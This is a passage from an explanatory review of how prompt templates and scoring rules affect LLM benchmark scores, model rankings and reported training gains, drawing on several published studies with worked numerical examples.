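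None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were released by the end of 2025, as was Qwen3, the newest family among the 50 open models. The two large models had low spreads, so it is reasonable to expect their successors to be less sensitive than the small open models too, but this is a guess based on two models and ten classification and multiple-choice tasks. The guess is even less reliable for the long written answers that newer models usually give.

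## Whether the sensitivity lies in the model or in the scoring

A model's score can change with the template because the model chooses different answers or because the scoring rule fails to recognise some of its answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. Under one template, it ends every response with a line such as "Answer: B". The parser, the program that extracts the answer, reads every response correctly, and the model scores 80%. Under another template, the model picks the same options, but on 25 of those 80 questions it writes something like "It's mostly nitrogen." The parser finds no letter in those responses and marks them wrong, so the score drops 25 points to 55%.

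Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature is of this kind. Their argument goes like this:

1. Rigid scoring rules mark some correct answers wrong because the model phrased them in an unexpected way.
2. A judge model, meaning a language model that compares each response with the reference answer, recognises these answers as correct.
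3. When a judge does the scoring, accuracy varies much less between templates, and models keep their ranking more often.
4. Reported prompt sensitivity is therefore largely an artifact of scoring and not a weakness of the models.

### The experiment

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. ARC-Challenge, GPQA Diamond and OpenbookQA (elementary science questions) were multiple-choice. NarrativeQA (questions about novels and film scripts), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions) required written answers.

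They compared the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a conventional scoring rule on every benchmark except SimpleQA, which had no such rule and was scored only by the judge. For multiple choice, the rule was probability ranking, which they ran only on the four open models. For NarrativeQA, it was word overlap, which gives "Fifty years" half credit if the reference answer is "50 years". For MATH, a program extracted the marked final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference.

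The largest change was on ARC-Challenge. Under probability ranking, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. It also fell for two older models, from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama 2 7B and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral 7B, so the robustness of newer models doesn't alone explain the small variation under a judge.

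The ranking of the models also became more stable. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the two templates' rankings, which is 1 if the models are in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average over all pairs.

| Benchmark | Probability ranking, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
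|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the two columns for the same four models. Adding three stronger models raises the correlation because nearly any template ranks them above the small ones. With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 on GPQA means the order still changed a good deal between templates. The judge improved the agreement on all three benchmarks, but it made the ranking close to stable only on ARC-Challenge.

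Two of the paper's figures can't be right as printed. It gives Gemma's accuracy under the judge a range of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.005 over the same 12 templates. For a range $R$ over $n$ templates, the standard deviation is smallest when one template is at each extreme and all the others are exactly halfway between, which gives

$$s_{\min} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{2n}} = \frac{0.17}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.035.$$

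That is seven times the reported value. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The small standard deviation is probably correct, since the paper reports almost the same value with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On NarrativeQA, the text gives a rank correlation of 0.40 under the conventional rule, but the table gives 0.59. The correlation with the judge is 0.87, so the improvement could be 0.47 or 0.28.

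### Why ranking failed on these templates

The first step of the argument, that a correct answer may come in unexpected words, fits NarrativeQA well but doesn't quite describe the multiple-choice results. The conventional rule there ranked options by probability, so the score didn't depend on the model's wording. Replacing ranking with a judge changed both how the model answered and how the evaluator graded the answer.

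The more likely fault on these benchmarks is a mismatch between the template and the strings the evaluator ranked. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask for a phrase such as "The answer is [choice]", so the option label shouldn't come immediately after the prompt. Four others label the options with numbers instead of letters. The paper doesn't specify which strings it ranked or at what position, but ranking the letters A to D at the start of the reply would not fit most of these templates.

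Gemma's scores suggest the same thing. Its lowest score, 25%, is what guessing would give with four options. Scores between 25% and 90% can have a standard deviation of at most 32.5 points, so Gemma's 28 means that most of its scores were near one end or the other. We would expect this pattern if ranking worked under some templates and failed completely under others. Verma's score of 21% on MMLU looks like the same fault, since it came from ranking letters at a position where they didn't reliably belong.

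If this is right, Gemma's large spread on ARC-Challenge was an artifact of the scoring. Under the same templates, the judge marked about 90% of its written answers correct. But the result is evidence against ranking labels that don't fit the template, and provides little evidence about ranking in general.

The MATH results support a similar reading. The rank correlation was 0.96 under both the conventional rule and the judge, so there was almost no artifact for the judge to remove. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a well-designed rule can be as consistent as a judge. The solved examples in the prompts probably also helped by showing the models how to mark their final answers.

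The templates also limit how far the conclusion generalizes. They are mostly paraphrases, written with the help of GPT-4o, and the multiple-choice ones also change the option labels. None reorders the options or changes the delimiter between few-shot examples, a change that produced the large spreads Su and colleagues found. The SimpleQA templates are a mild test because they only add an opening sentence, such as an encouragement to think carefully.

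Better scoring can't remove every kind of sensitivity. If a model picks the first option because it comes first, a judge will correctly mark that answer wrong whenever the right option is elsewhere. The same is true if the order of the examples leads the model to a wrong answer. So the experiment shows that scoring can cause very large spreads, but not that it causes most of the spreads in other studies.

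### How far to trust a judge

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade one model's answers by hand. The students graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, or 600 answers per benchmark. Hua and colleagues compared the students' majority verdict with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

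Kappa between the judge and the students was at least 0.97 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and SimpleQA, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The students agreed with one another only about as well on NarrativeQA (0.69), so the low figure probably reflects answers that are hard to grade. These results are good evidence that the judge can recognise a correct answer when it has the reference. They are weaker evidence about comparisons between models, because all the multiple-choice answers the students graded came from Gemma 2 9B. The judge could be accurate on Gemma's answers but too strict or lenient on another model's.

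The choice of judge mattered little for six of the seven models on ARC-Challenge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged them itself.

Some judge models are not accurate enough for this work. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with reference labels from a large language model, which had agreed with human evaluators on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. On MMLU answers, a rule-based scorer matched the labels 88.1% of the time. Qwen3-14B matched them 98.6% of the time, but JudgeLM-33B, a model built for judging, matched them only 66.6% of the time. A small classifier that they trained for the task reached 98.5%, so a reliable judge doesn't have to be large.

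Judges are themselves sensitive to prompts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judge models the same items under two differently worded instructions. One instruction might ask whether a statement is factually correct, and the other whether it is accurate. They also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge contradicted itself without any rewording. Among judges that were reasonably consistent on repeats, rewording lowered agreement by a further 5.7 percentage points for factual accuracy and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports even larger effects, with kappas ranging from 0.0 to 0.7 across near-synonymous judging prompts.

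These results don't overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues, because the tasks are different. *JudgeSense* gave its factual-accuracy judges no reference answer, so they had to rely on facts from their training, which is harder than checking whether two answers match. Hua and colleagues also kept the judging prompt fixed for each benchmark while they varied the templates, so a change in the judge's wording can't explain any variation between templates. But a different judging prompt might still have changed every model's score, and some models might have gained more than others.

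### Steady scores can hide changing answers

The students gave a model's answers to the same question the same grade under all 12 templates for 86% of the sampled questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH, and only 52% on GPQA. On the other questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. A rigid parser can't have caused these changes, because people did the grading.

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect, which is fair for most pairs of templates. Their kappa between templates on GPQA is 0.67, so two templates disagree about a third as often as they would by chance. Chance disagreement between "right" and "wrong" can't exceed 50%, so two randomly chosen templates disagree on at most about 16% of questions. Many of the questions with mixed grades must have only one or two templates whose grades differ from the rest.

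Even so, 16% is a lot of changed answers for a score that hardly changes. On a test of 200 questions, that is 32 questions. If each is equally likely to change in either direction, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the typical net change is about 6 questions, or 3 points. The benchmark average can therefore be fairly stable even when the model is sensitive to the prompt on individual questions. This matters to someone who asks a model one question, and to a researcher who wants to know which questions a new method fixed.

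### Ranking and written answers in a second study

Seleznyov and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about scoring. Their comparison of remedies covered eight open models and 52 tasks, and they scored answers both by probability ranking and by greedy decoding with exact matching, which gives credit only if the model's tidied text matches the expected answer exactly. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across formats in brackets.

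| Model | Greedy decoding, exact match | Probability ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48 (14) | 58 (3) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 (16) | 66 (1.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 (5.5) | 63 (3) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46 (5.5) | 46 (4.5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56 (6.5) | 57 (4.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49 (6) | 55 (4) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59 (6) | 61 (4) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63 (7) | 67 (2) |

Accuracy varied more with written answers for all eight models, and Seleznyov and colleagues recommend ranking where possible. The conflict with the other study is especially clear for Gemma 2 9B. In Seleznyov and colleagues' study, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points under ranking and 16 with written answers, whereas the other study's figures on ARC-Challenge were 28 and 0.5.

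Both results can hold because the prompts and the matching rules were different. Seleznyov and colleagues put two solved examples in every prompt, in the same format as the question, which showed exactly what belonged in the answer slot. Most of their tasks were classifications with a few fixed labels, such as "Yes" and "No". Ranking works well here because the allowed answers are likely continuations of the prompt. Hua and colleagues used multiple-choice templates with no solved examples, and in many of them a bare letter was an unlikely continuation.

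The methods for scoring written answers differed widely. Exact matching gives no credit for "Yes, it is" when the expected answer is "Yes", while a judge accepts either reply. Under exact matching, a format that makes the model's answers slightly longer can lower its score sharply. The instability that Seleznyov and colleagues attribute to greedy decoding may therefore come largely from exact matching.

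Neither study had a judge grade the written answers that exact matching had scored, a test that would settle this. Some of the variation would probably remain with a judge, because a model's answers are likely to change more easily on questions it finds hard. Gemma got about 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, compared with 55% to 66% on the 52 tasks.

The exact-matching rule may also explain part of the low spreads of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Their prompt included an instruction, in capitals, to output only the answer. If a model reliably follows this instruction, exact matching rejects few of its correct answers because of their format. A low spread could therefore reflect consistent output formatting as well as stable answer choices.

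### How a scoring fault creates a false gap

A parser that misses correct answers tells us nothing bad about what the model knows, but it can still distort a comparison. Let $k$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and $r$ the share of those correct answers that the parser reads. If the parser never credits a wrong answer, the model scores $k \times r$, and the measured gap between models A and B is

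$$k_A r_A - k_B r_B.$$

The model from the start of this section has $k = 0.80$ and, under the second template, $r = 55/80$, or about 0.69. Suppose another model gets only 70% of the questions right but always writes the letter, so the parser reads all its answers. The better model should lead by 10 points, but it trails by 15. If the parser had missed the same share of both models' correct answers, the scores would have been 55% and 48%, and the better model would still have led by 7 points. Using the same parser for both models is therefore fair only if it reads both models' answers equally well.

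Scoring rules often affect models unequally. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked 36 open models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer, then graded the same responses with a conventional rule and with the reference labels. On multiple-choice questions, using the rule instead of the labels lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 23.8 points and dropped it about 18 places in the ranking, while Gemma 3 4B gained 0.3 points and rose about 6 places. The scoring rule alone shifted the gap between the two models by about 24 points in favour of the much smaller one.

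Only 0.5 points of Qwen's loss came from responses in which the parser couldn't find an answer. The rest came from answers that the parser found but the matching rule rejected, as might happen with "B. nitrogen" in place of "B". A low rate of extraction failures is therefore not enough to show that the scoring is sound. On mathematics problems, by contrast, Llama 3 70B lost 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the parser couldn't find the answer. The 8B version lost only 5.4.

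Whether the model is at fault for an answer the parser can't read depends on what the prompt asked for and what the score is meant to measure. The evaluator is at fault if the prompt template never asked for a single letter. If it did and the model wrote a paragraph, the model failed to follow an instruction, though it may have known the answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts such answers as wrong for this reason. It then rescores its Korean results with a better extraction procedure and concludes that the parser is unlikely to explain the differences between its Korean and English rankings.

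Reporting more than one score makes it easier to tell whether the sensitivity lies in the model or in the scoring. *INCLUDE-2.0* gives a strict score, which requires a well-formed answer tag, and a lenient one, which also accepts a bare letter or a phrase such as "the answer is B". *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends multiple-choice responses that its parser can't read to a judge, and records which method graded each one. If the judge can't resolve a response either, the benchmark leaves it out of the total.

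Excluding unreadable responses gives an accurate score only if they are correct about as often as the rest. In the example, the parser misses 25 correct answers. If it reads all 20 wrong ones, excluding the unreadable responses gives 55 out of 75, or 73%. This is closer to the true 80% than the 55% from counting them as wrong, but still too low.

If a model's sensitivity to prompts comes mostly from the scoring, as Hua and colleagues argue, the model is more reliable than its scores indicate. But a gap reported in a published comparison that used the same scoring may be no more trustworthy as a result.

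## When the better system depends on the prompt

A template can change a system's score a great deal without changing how that system compares with another. If an awkward separator lowers two models' scores by 10 points each, the gap between them stays the same. The comparison becomes unreliable only if the template changes the two scores by different amounts.

To see this exactly, we can split each score into parts. Write the score of system $m$ under prompt template $p$ as

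$$Y_{mp} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mp}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all the systems and templates in the comparison. The system effect $\alpha_m$ is the system's average minus $\mu$, and the prompt effect $\beta_p$ is the template's average minus $\mu$. The prompt-by-system interaction $\gamma_{mp}$ is the template's effect on this system minus its average effect across systems. The noise $\varepsilon_{mp}$ is the part that would change if we ran the same system on the same prompt again.

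Now give systems A and B the same template and subtract:

$$Y_{Ap} - Y_{Bp} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ap} - \gamma_{Bp}) + (\varepsilon_{Ap} - \varepsilon_{Bp}).$$

The overall mean and the prompt effect cancel when one system's score is subtracted from another's on the same prompt. A template that lowers every score by 20 points leaves the gap unchanged, so a large spread across prompts is not enough reason to dismiss a comparison. The interaction between system and prompt remains in the gap and can reverse it. The table compares system A with two possible rivals.

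| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| System B, first case | 75 | 57 | 18 |
| A's lead, first case | +5 | +5 | |
| System B, second case | 74 | 66 | 8 |
| A's lead, second case | +6 | −4 | |

In the first case, both systems score 18 points lower under template 2, and A leads by 5 points under both templates. The overall mean is 68.5, A's system effect is +2.5, and template 1's effect is +9. These add up to 80, A's score under template 1, so the interaction is zero.

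In the second case, B scores only 8 points lower under template 2, so A's 6-point lead becomes a 4-point deficit. The overall mean (70.5), A's system effect (+0.5) and template 1's effect (+6.5) add up to 77.5, but A scores 80 under template 1. The 2.5-point difference is A's interaction with that template. B's is −2.5, so the interactions add 5 points to A's lead under template 1 and subtract 5 under template 2. The system effects differ by only 1 point, so A falls behind under template 2.

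The lead reverses in the second case, even though B's spread is smaller there. From one template to another, the gap between the two systems can't change by more than the sum of their spreads, so a lead larger than that sum can't reverse within the set of templates. A smaller lead may reverse, and we have to check the gap on each template to find out.

Scores can vary widely across prompts without changing which model ranks higher. Su and colleagues varied the delimiter between examples, and in their full MMLU results, Llama 3.1 70B and 8B had spreads of 16 and 18 points. The 70B model still led under all 30 delimiters, by 23.6 to 41.5 points.

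Adding questions reduces the noise but not the interaction between prompt and system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point with a similar equation for benchmarks graded by judge models, with judges in place of prompts. Only more judges can average out a judge's tendency to favour one system, and by the same reasoning only more prompts can average out a template's. The study also repeats every measurement three times, because a single run can't separate the most detailed interaction from noise.

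### How often the leader changes

Sclar and colleagues took cases where one model beat another by at least 2 points under one prompt format, and computed how often the other model won by at least 2 points under a different format. Over 53 tasks, the probability of such a reversal was 14.1% between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

They used McNemar's test to check whether noise could explain the reversals. The test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 200 such questions out of 1,000. If neither model is better, each should get about 100 of them right. A split of 112 to 88, a lead of 2.4 percentage points, is just enough to be significant in a one-sided test.

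In 76% of the reversals between the two LLaMA models, each model was significantly better than the other under one of the two formats, so either result would have looked sound if published alone. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, the figure was 47%. If a researcher found that one LLaMA model led the other by at least 2 points, there was therefore about an 11% chance that another format would reverse the order, with both results significant.

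These are results on single tasks with models from 2023, and some of the tasks were hard for both models. Leads reversed because the format that works better on one model often works worse on another. The better of two formats on one model was also better on the other for only 57% of format pairs between LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, and 56% between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, when chance would give 50%. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was only 61%. Many pairs of formats have nearly equal accuracy, so noise pulls these figures towards 50%, and the true agreement is probably somewhat higher.

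Su and colleagues make a stronger claim, that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU results support this for the three smaller open models, but only if the models get different delimiters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.0% with the newline, higher than Qwen 2.5 7B with the dollar sign (40.1%) and Gemma 2 9B with the question mark (30.8%). Llama 3.1 8B never came first when all three used the same delimiter. Llama 3.1 70B led all three by at least 12 points under every shared delimiter, and its worst score was above Gemma's best.

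Whether Qwen or Gemma scores higher on MMLU depends on the delimiter, even when both models use the same one. Qwen led with 25 of the 30 characters tested, and Gemma led with the other five, which include the newline. Qwen's largest lead was 18.6 points, with the colon, and Gemma's was 7.7, with the number sign. On average Qwen led by 6.4 points, and the standard deviation of the gap was 6.6. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can account for less than 1 point of that standard deviation, and nearly all of it comes from the delimiter affecting the two models differently.

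On the other benchmarks, the choice of delimiter had little effect on which of the same two models led. Gemma led under all 30 delimiters on ARC-Challenge, by at least 11 points, and Qwen led under 28 of them on CommonsenseQA. Whether the prompt format changes the ranking therefore depends on the combination of models, templates and benchmark, so a test on one benchmark can't show that the ranking will hold across formats on another.

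### Comparisons of prompting methods

The equation also applies when the systems compared are the same model with different methods added. Voronov and colleagues compared methods for in-context learning, where a model learns a task from solved examples in its prompt. They used 19 base models and four text-classification datasets, and tested each method under 10 random templates with each of three sets of examples.

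Some of the methods change how the model's probabilities become an answer. Direct prompting picks the label with the highest probability after the text. Calibration measures the model's bias toward each label when a placeholder replaces the text, then corrects for it. Channel prompting picks the label that makes the text most probable.

Calibration and Channel generally scored higher than direct prompting, but for several models and datasets their score ranges overlapped substantially with that of direct prompting. A researcher who tested direct prompting with a good template and Calibration with a poor one could have reported that Calibration lowers scores.

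Results on the film-review dataset SST-2 suggest that Calibration helped Llama 2 70B mostly by making up for templates that worked badly. With a single template, Calibration averaged 88% and direct prompting 83%. Calibration's advantage disappeared when Voronov and colleagues averaged predictions over five templates, with direct prompting reaching 95% and Calibration 94%. On Llama 2 13B, Calibration kept most of its advantage, leading by 9 points with single templates and 8 with averaging.

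Other methods change which examples go into the prompt. ITM selects the examples that best convey the task, according to a separately trained model. z-ICL builds its own examples by finding texts similar to the question and giving them random labels. The papers that proposed these methods each used one template, and the templates differed. Over a common set of templates, ITM usually had a higher average than randomly chosen examples, but its scores still varied widely. z-ICL's scores were steadier but lower than those of random examples.

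Voronov and colleagues combined both methods with direct prompting, and their random templates may not include the original ones, so their experiment isn't a strict replication of either method. The results are good evidence that the reported gains depend on the template, but weaker evidence of how large the gains would be in the original set-ups.

They also asked whether one good template would work for every model and method. For each model and method, they ranked 30 templates and took the best 10. They compared pairs of these lists by intersection over union, the number of templates on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists drawn at random would share 3.3 templates on average, for a value of about 0.2.

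The average over the models ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 between pairs of methods, depending on the dataset and the pair, which corresponds to four to seven shared templates out of 10. The value rarely exceeded 0.5 between pairs of models, even within one family. Good templates therefore transferred somewhat better than chance, but not reliably enough for a template tuned on one system to be a fair choice for another.

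### Rankings over many templates and on newer models

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues compared whole rankings under paraphrased instructions. The rankings were usually only weakly or moderately correlated, according to the summary in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) by Polo, Xu and colleagues.

Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU under 100 templates. Averaged over the benchmark's 57 subjects, Llama 3 70B Instruct came first under every template. But on single subjects, the spread in scores across templates averaged around 10 points for most models, and the best model changed with the template.

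These results are compatible because averaging over subjects cancels much of the interaction between model and template. A template that suits one model in law may not suit it in chemistry. The best model also led by too much for the remaining interaction to change its rank. A ranking on a broad benchmark is therefore more reliable than a ranking on one of its parts, and the top of a ranking can stay the same across templates even when the order in the middle changes.

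*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found the same pattern with 15 models. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, or 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Neighbouring models were only 0.017 apart on average, so a typical model's score could move by twice the distance to its neighbour. Models in the middle of the table changed places, while the strong and weak ones stayed clearly apart. *MÖVE* treats the changes in the middle as mostly meaningless, which seems right. A claim that one model has overtaken a close rival therefore needs results from more than one prompt.

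*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found larger changes when it gave each of six models its own best prompt instead of the standard prompt from HELM, a widely used evaluation suite. Average accuracy rose by 6%, and rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks. Qwen3 4B came last on all seven with the standard prompt, but with its best prompt it slightly outscored Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size, on three of them. The reasoning model o3 Mini stayed first overall, but its average rank worsened from 1.29 to 1.57.

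Hua and colleagues found steadier rankings when a judge model graded the answers, so some reversals come from the scoring. But the judge's own prompt can also interact with the models being graded, raising some models' scores more than others'. Polo and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, 100 different judging prompts and left the prompts of the four graded models unchanged. Some judging prompts raised every model's score, a prompt effect that doesn't change the ranking by itself. The ranking still changed in 36% of cases. The four models were similar in ability, so small interactions were enough to reorder them.

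In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judging prompt's effect on rankings depended on what the judge assessed. For factual correctness on SQuAD v2, a reading test, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between judging prompts, and GPT-4o's place ranged from first to third. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, no ranks changed. Each ranking used only 100 samples, averaged over three sets, so noise may have added to the changes on SQuAD.

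### "Everyone used the same prompt"

Papers often defend a comparison by noting that every system received the same prompt, which answers one serious objection. If A and B get different templates $p$ and $q$, the gap between their scores also includes the difference in prompt effects, $\beta_p - \beta_q$. In the first case of the example, A leads by 5 points under either template. But A scores 62 under template 2 and B scores 75 under template 1, so a paper that used those templates would report a 13-point lead for B, the weaker system.

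Using the same prompt for every model removes that error, but the gap between models can still depend on which prompt is used. For example, Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B from the Hugging Face leaderboard and Meta's model card. Each source used one prompt for both models, yet Llama 3 8B led by 0.8 points in one and 11 in the other.

So "the same prompt" is one standard of fairness among several, and each answers a different question.

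| Standard | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One shared prompt | Which system does better under this particular template? |
| Each system's native template | Which does better when used as its developer recommends? |
| Best prompt for each, with equal search | Which can do better after the same amount of tuning? |
| Average over many prompts | Which does better under a template picked at random from this set? |

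Which model scores higher can depend on how the comparison treats the delimiter, even on the same data. When both models use a newline, Gemma 2 9B beats Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU by 1.6 points. When each uses its best delimiter, which is the exclamation mark for both, Qwen wins by 4.9 points. Qwen's average lead across all 30 delimiters is 6.4 points. The newline result is the most relevant to readers of published evaluations because the newline is the usual delimiter.

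#### One shared prompt

A shared prompt is the right standard when the prompt is fixed for outside reasons. For example, a company that wants to replace the model in a product built around one prompt needs to know which model does better with that prompt. Sclar and colleagues accept a single format for this kind of use. The result becomes misleading when someone treats it as a general comparison of the systems.

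Comparing two systems on a shared prompt is especially misleading if someone tuned the prompt on one of them. Suppose A and B are equally good on average, and each has a standard deviation of 3 points over templates. The evaluator tries 10 templates on A and uses A's best one for both. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so A gains 4.6 points. B's expected gain is A's gain multiplied by the correlation between their scores. If that correlation is 0.35, as it is for Qwen and Gemma over the 30 delimiters, B gains 1.6 points. A then appears to be 3 points better, although neither system is better on average.

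Researchers usually develop a new method by testing it repeatedly, so this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Voronov and colleagues warn of the same problem when researchers test one method on several models. If the prompt format was tuned on one model, the results will underestimate how well the method works on the others.

#### Each system's native template

A native template may be a chat template, the prompt from a developer's own evaluation, or the prompt from the paper that proposed a method. Using one avoids penalizing a model for an unfamiliar layout, and gives results close to what a customer who follows the documentation would get.

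However, the prompts now differ, so their effects no longer cancel. One developer's template may include more examples or ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the developer may have spent far longer writing it. The gap then reflects the developers' skill and effort in writing prompts as well as the quality of their models. Some systems, such as base models, have no native template, and researchers may have published an older method with whatever template they happened to use.

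*One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows how this can distort MTEB, the main leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. MTEB allows contributors to supply their own prompts. When one model received its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, the rankings changed noticeably. In a more extreme test, the others received their worst or default prompts, and every model in the study could then reach first place, including the one that had ranked last. MTEB contributors don't control their rivals' prompts, but the writer of a paper usually controls the prompts for all the models compared.

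#### The best prompt for each system

Comparing systems using the best prompt found for each is a good standard for someone who will tune the prompt before using the system. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it for choosing a model to build an application on, and Voronov and colleagues consider it one of two reliable standards for comparing methods.

The systems being compared have to get an equal search over templates, because the best score rises with the number of templates tried. If a system's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across templates, the best of 10 templates is on average 4.6 points above a random one, and the best of 30 is 6.1 above. If one system gets 30 attempts and an equally good rival gets one, the first will appear about 6 points better. "Equal" can mean, for example, the same number of templates, the same amount of computation or the same hours of a person's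 time, so a paper should specify which.

Even when each system is tried with the same number of prompts, comparing best scores favors systems whose scores vary more. Suppose two systems both average 70%, with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points. After 10 prompts each, their best scores will be about 73% and 79%. The second system is better for someone who can tune the prompt, but risky for someone who can't.

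Noise also inflates the winning template's score. If 10 templates all have a true score of 70% and each is tested on a different set of 100 questions, the best will appear to score about 77%. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that evaluators often assume a winning prompt will stay the winner when the random seed or the sample of questions changes. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes the false gain, although the chosen template may still not be the best.

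#### The average over many prompts

Averaging scores across templates measures how a system performs under a typical template and reduces the influence of any one interaction between system and template. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it for measuring robustness. If the systems share all the templates, the prompt effects also cancel, as they do with one shared prompt.

Deciding which templates belong in the set is difficult. Qwen's 6.4-point lead over Gemma is an average that weights the newline, the question mark and the percent sign equally. More weight on the newline would have reduced or eliminated the lead. No set of templates is neutral, so the set should resemble the prompts people would use for the purpose at hand.

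The templates also have to measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. If half the templates allowed reasoning and half didn't, the average would combine scores from two different tasks, and nobody faces that mixture in practice.

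An average can also hide differences between templates that matter to users. In the second case of the example, A leads by 1 point on average, but depending on the template it leads by 6 or trails by 4. Polo and colleagues therefore prefer to report several points of the distribution. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile describes what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile describes what might happen to a user who knows nothing about prompting. A model with the higher median can still have the lower 5th percentile.

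## How a poorly prompted baseline creates an apparent training gain

A paper on a new training method usually reports a gain, which is the trained model's score minus the starting model's score. The training often includes thousands of questions in the template that the test uses, while the starting model has not encountered that template before the test. This difference can affect the reported gain, even though the two models share most of what they learned and therefore look safer to compare than models from two laboratories.

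Suppose an untrained model scores 49% under the training template and 65% under the template that suits it best. After training, it scores 66% under the training template and no higher under any other. A paper that compares only the two scores under the training template would report a gain of 17 points, although a better prompt would have brought the untrained model within 1 point of the trained one.

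Let $Y_T$ and $Y_B$ be the scores of the trained and untrained models under the paper's template, and $M_T$ and $M_B$ their best scores over some set of templates. Then

$$Y_T - Y_B = (M_T - M_B) + (M_B - Y_B) - (M_T - Y_T).$$

The reported gain equals the gain when each model gets its best template, plus the untrained model's shortfall, minus the trained model's shortfall. A model's shortfall is the number of points it loses because the paper's template doesn't suit it. In the example, 17 = 1 + 16 − 0. Training on a template tends to shrink the trained model's shortfall. The untrained model's shortfall stays in the reported gain unless someone looks for a better prompt for the baseline, and researchers with a new method have little incentive to look.

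### Learning where to put the answer

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model answers questions, mostly in mathematics or programming, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. A correct answer gets no reward if the program can't find it. The model can therefore get more reward either by solving more problems or by putting more of its answers where the program can find them. In mathematics, that is usually inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the answer.

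In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a reported gain comes from the second route. Lyu tested released 7-billion-parameter models trained with RLVR, mainly on mathematics, and their base models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are outside the subject of the training. Lyu scored the same responses twice, once with answer-extraction programs copied from public code and once with a program that reads a stated answer either in the box or in the text.

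The public programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points across the four pairs of models with a clear gain. The second program found a gain of 4.0 points in the same responses, so 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the answer appeared. When language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%.

The base models mostly wrote something like "The answer is B" in plain text. Only 26.6% of their readable responses contained a box, compared with 58.3% for the trained models. Asking for the box in the prompt reduced the share of the gain due to format only from 86% to 79%, so an evaluator can't assume that a base model will follow a format instruction.

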